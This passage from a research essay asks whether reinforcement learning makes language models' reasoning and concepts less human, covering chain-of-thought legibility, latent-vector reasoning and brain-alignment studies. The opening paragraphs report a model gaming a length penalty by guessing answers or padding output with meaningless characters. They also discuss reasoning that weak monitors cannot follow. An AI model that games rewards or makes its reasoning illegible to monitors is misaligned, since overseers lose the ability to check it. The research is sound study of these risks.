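The same project tried to produce shorthand by penalizing attempts that were too long or too short. With a target of 50 tokens, the larger model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly guessed the answer. When the target shrank gradually, the model's reasoning fell to about 180 tokens and stayed mostly legible, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. Rewarding the model for moving away from its original behavior also failed to produce shorthand. The model often solved the problem in plain language and then added a long string of meaningless characters.

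These results favor sampling and residue, but only for small models and short runs. One reader of the post suggests that models would eventually find some use for the nonsense because it is there. This is plausible because a nonsense word that happens to appear more often in successful attempts gets the same reinforcement as a useful one.

The wording of a model's reasoning matters less when the model can solve the task without writing any steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short. This effect shrank during reinforcement learning on 19 of 40 tasks, and was close to zero at the end on 18. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. Models could solve many of the tasks without writing any steps, so rewarding the answer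 put little pressure on the text. Useful shorthand is more likely on tasks that models can't solve without writing down intermediate results.

Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, which matters when developers use a cheaper model as a monitor. A judge that rates grammar and vocabulary, like the one in the LessWrong experiments, could give a high score to well-written reasoning that skips steps a weaker reader needs.

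### Reasoning without words

Some models can do part of their reasoning without writing words. A language model normally converts its final vector into a token and feeds that token back in as the next input. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 1,536 16-bit numbers can hold up to 24,576 bits. The model can still access its earlier activations through attention, but only the token returns to the first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector back in instead of a token.

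Nobody has examples of correct reasoning vectors, so Coconut starts with solutions in words and gradually replaces their steps with vectors. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage k as

L = −log P(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | hₖ, x),

where x is the problem, hₖ is the vector that replaces the first k steps, and sₖ₊₁ to s_M are the remaining steps. Suppose a shop has 12 mugs, 3 of them break, and each of the rest sells for $4. If a vector replaces the step "12 − 3 = 9", it has to make "9 × 4 = 36" likely. It could do that by representing the 9, the 36 or both. The loss doesn't require it to preserve the missing sentence.

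Human-style solutions still guide this training, because the vectors have to predict the steps that remain in words. Reinforcement learning could remove that influence by rewarding only the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) explores this with the algorithm DeepSeek used, but notes that reasoning in vectors has done worse on mathematics than reasoning in words. This may be because choosing a token commits a model to one path, which makes exact calculation easier but early mistakes more damaging.

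Words therefore still help with performance as well as readability. Models can act only by producing tokens, which is probably one reason they organize their concepts around words. If they came to reason better in vectors, they would lose that reason. Their concepts wouldn't necessarily become less human, since vision models trained without captions also represent many human distinctions.

### The same models before and after

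Studdiford and colleagues tested models' concepts most directly, by comparing how closely the models agreed with people at successive stages of training. The table gives the scores for the three models that went through all four stages. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
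| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brought Llama closer to people, hardly changed the larger OLMo model, and moved the smaller OLMo model further from them. The average score fell only from 0.372 to 0.360, and all three models still ended up closer to people than they were after pretraining. But three runs are too few to establish a typical effect, especially since their results differ so much.

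In a much larger test of behavior, however, post-trained models predicted people's responses less well than their pretrained versions did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. A model reads the transcript of a session and predicts each response, and its score is −log P(the person's response), so lower is better. Models trained for reasoning scored 0.14 standard deviations worse than their pretrained versions, and instruction-tuned models scored 0.11 worse.

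One possible cause is overconfidence. If people choose one of two options 70% of the time, a model that gives that option a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93, although both rate the same option as more likely. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also predicted the most likely response less accurately, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

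The two studies disagree about post-training partly because their methods favor different models. Studdiford and colleagues asked isolated questions, which disadvantages pretrained models that haven't learned to follow instructions. Binz and colleagues' transcripts usually contain the instructions and the person's earlier responses, so a pretrained model only has to continue the text. Their result also covers more than concepts. The gaps were largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. In reasoning, a model may differ from people simply because its training rewarded it for avoiding human errors. Psycholinguistics is more relevant to concepts because it includes judgments of word similarity. Neither area's results separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training.

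A model can also match the average person while losing the differences between people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used language models to simulate populations and compared the variation within each simulated individual to the variation across the population. No model produced as much diversity as humans show, and models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than models with only instruction tuning. Studdiford and colleagues' score would not detect this loss of diversity, because it compares each model with a single set of vectors for all people.

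### How strong is the case for loosening?

The best argument that reinforcement learning makes a model's concepts less human comes from the trend in recent models. Binz and colleagues found that the gap in how well pretrained and instruction-tuned models predict people grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer pretrained models predicted people better. Studdiford and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. A reward for correct answers doesn't encourage a model to keep human distinctions that don't help with the task. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts fit this argument, although it didn't start from human text. But the comparisons of language models can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes.

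The best argument that reinforcement learning does not loosen a model's tie to human concepts is that models start with those concepts and the training rarely rewards discarding them. Most internal features survived the short training runs that researchers have examined, and the three models in the table remained closer to people than their pretrained versions. The tasks also contain many human categories, since people wrote most of the software and mathematics behind them. Developers can counteract drift, as DeepSeek did with its language reward. Post-training can also bring models closer to people. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on responses from psychology experiments, predicted people better on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

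The case that reinforcement learning doesn't make a model's concepts less human is stronger for everyday concepts in the models tested so far than for long training runs on specialized tasks, since tests with household objects would miss any new distinctions a model learns from such tasks.

### A test with the same brain recordings

No study seems to have compared how well a language model matches brain responses before and after reinforcement learning. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) comes close by comparing language models with reinforcement learning agents on brain recordings of people playing video games. But these are different networks, so the comparison can't show how reinforcement learning changes a single model.

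Researchers could detect a loss of human-likeness in language models by comparing them before and after training, a method already used with vision models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine models before and after training that moved them toward human similarity judgments. Their accuracy at predicting people's choices among three objects rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, and their average correlation with activity in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, rose from 0.352 to 0.404.

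To test the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would train several copies of one pretrained model and save versions throughout a long run. One control would learn from human solutions to the same problems, with updates of similar size. Another would get random rewards, to separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from that of training on the model's own text. Each condition would need several runs because the three models in the table differed so much.

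At every stage, the researchers would measure similarity from the model's answers and from its activations at layers chosen in advance. When asking for answers, they would include worked examples to reduce problems with the question format. The items would include clear categories such as animals and tools, close pairs such as mugs and cups, and concepts from the training tasks such as types of programming error. The researchers would use typicality ratings to test the structure within categories, and individual people's responses to check whether the model still covers the range of human opinion.

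The proposed experiment could use existing kinds of brain recordings. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared language models with scans of three people listening to stories, 49 listening to *Le Petit Prince*, and ten reading short passages. Before reinforcement learning, researchers would fit a linear map from the model's activations to such scans. They would then apply that map unchanged to later versions of the model, and also fit a new map for each version. If only the new maps predict brain activity well, the model still has the relevant information but encodes it differently. If the new maps also fail, while those for the control groups still work, reinforcement learning has probably removed something that the model and the human brain had in common.
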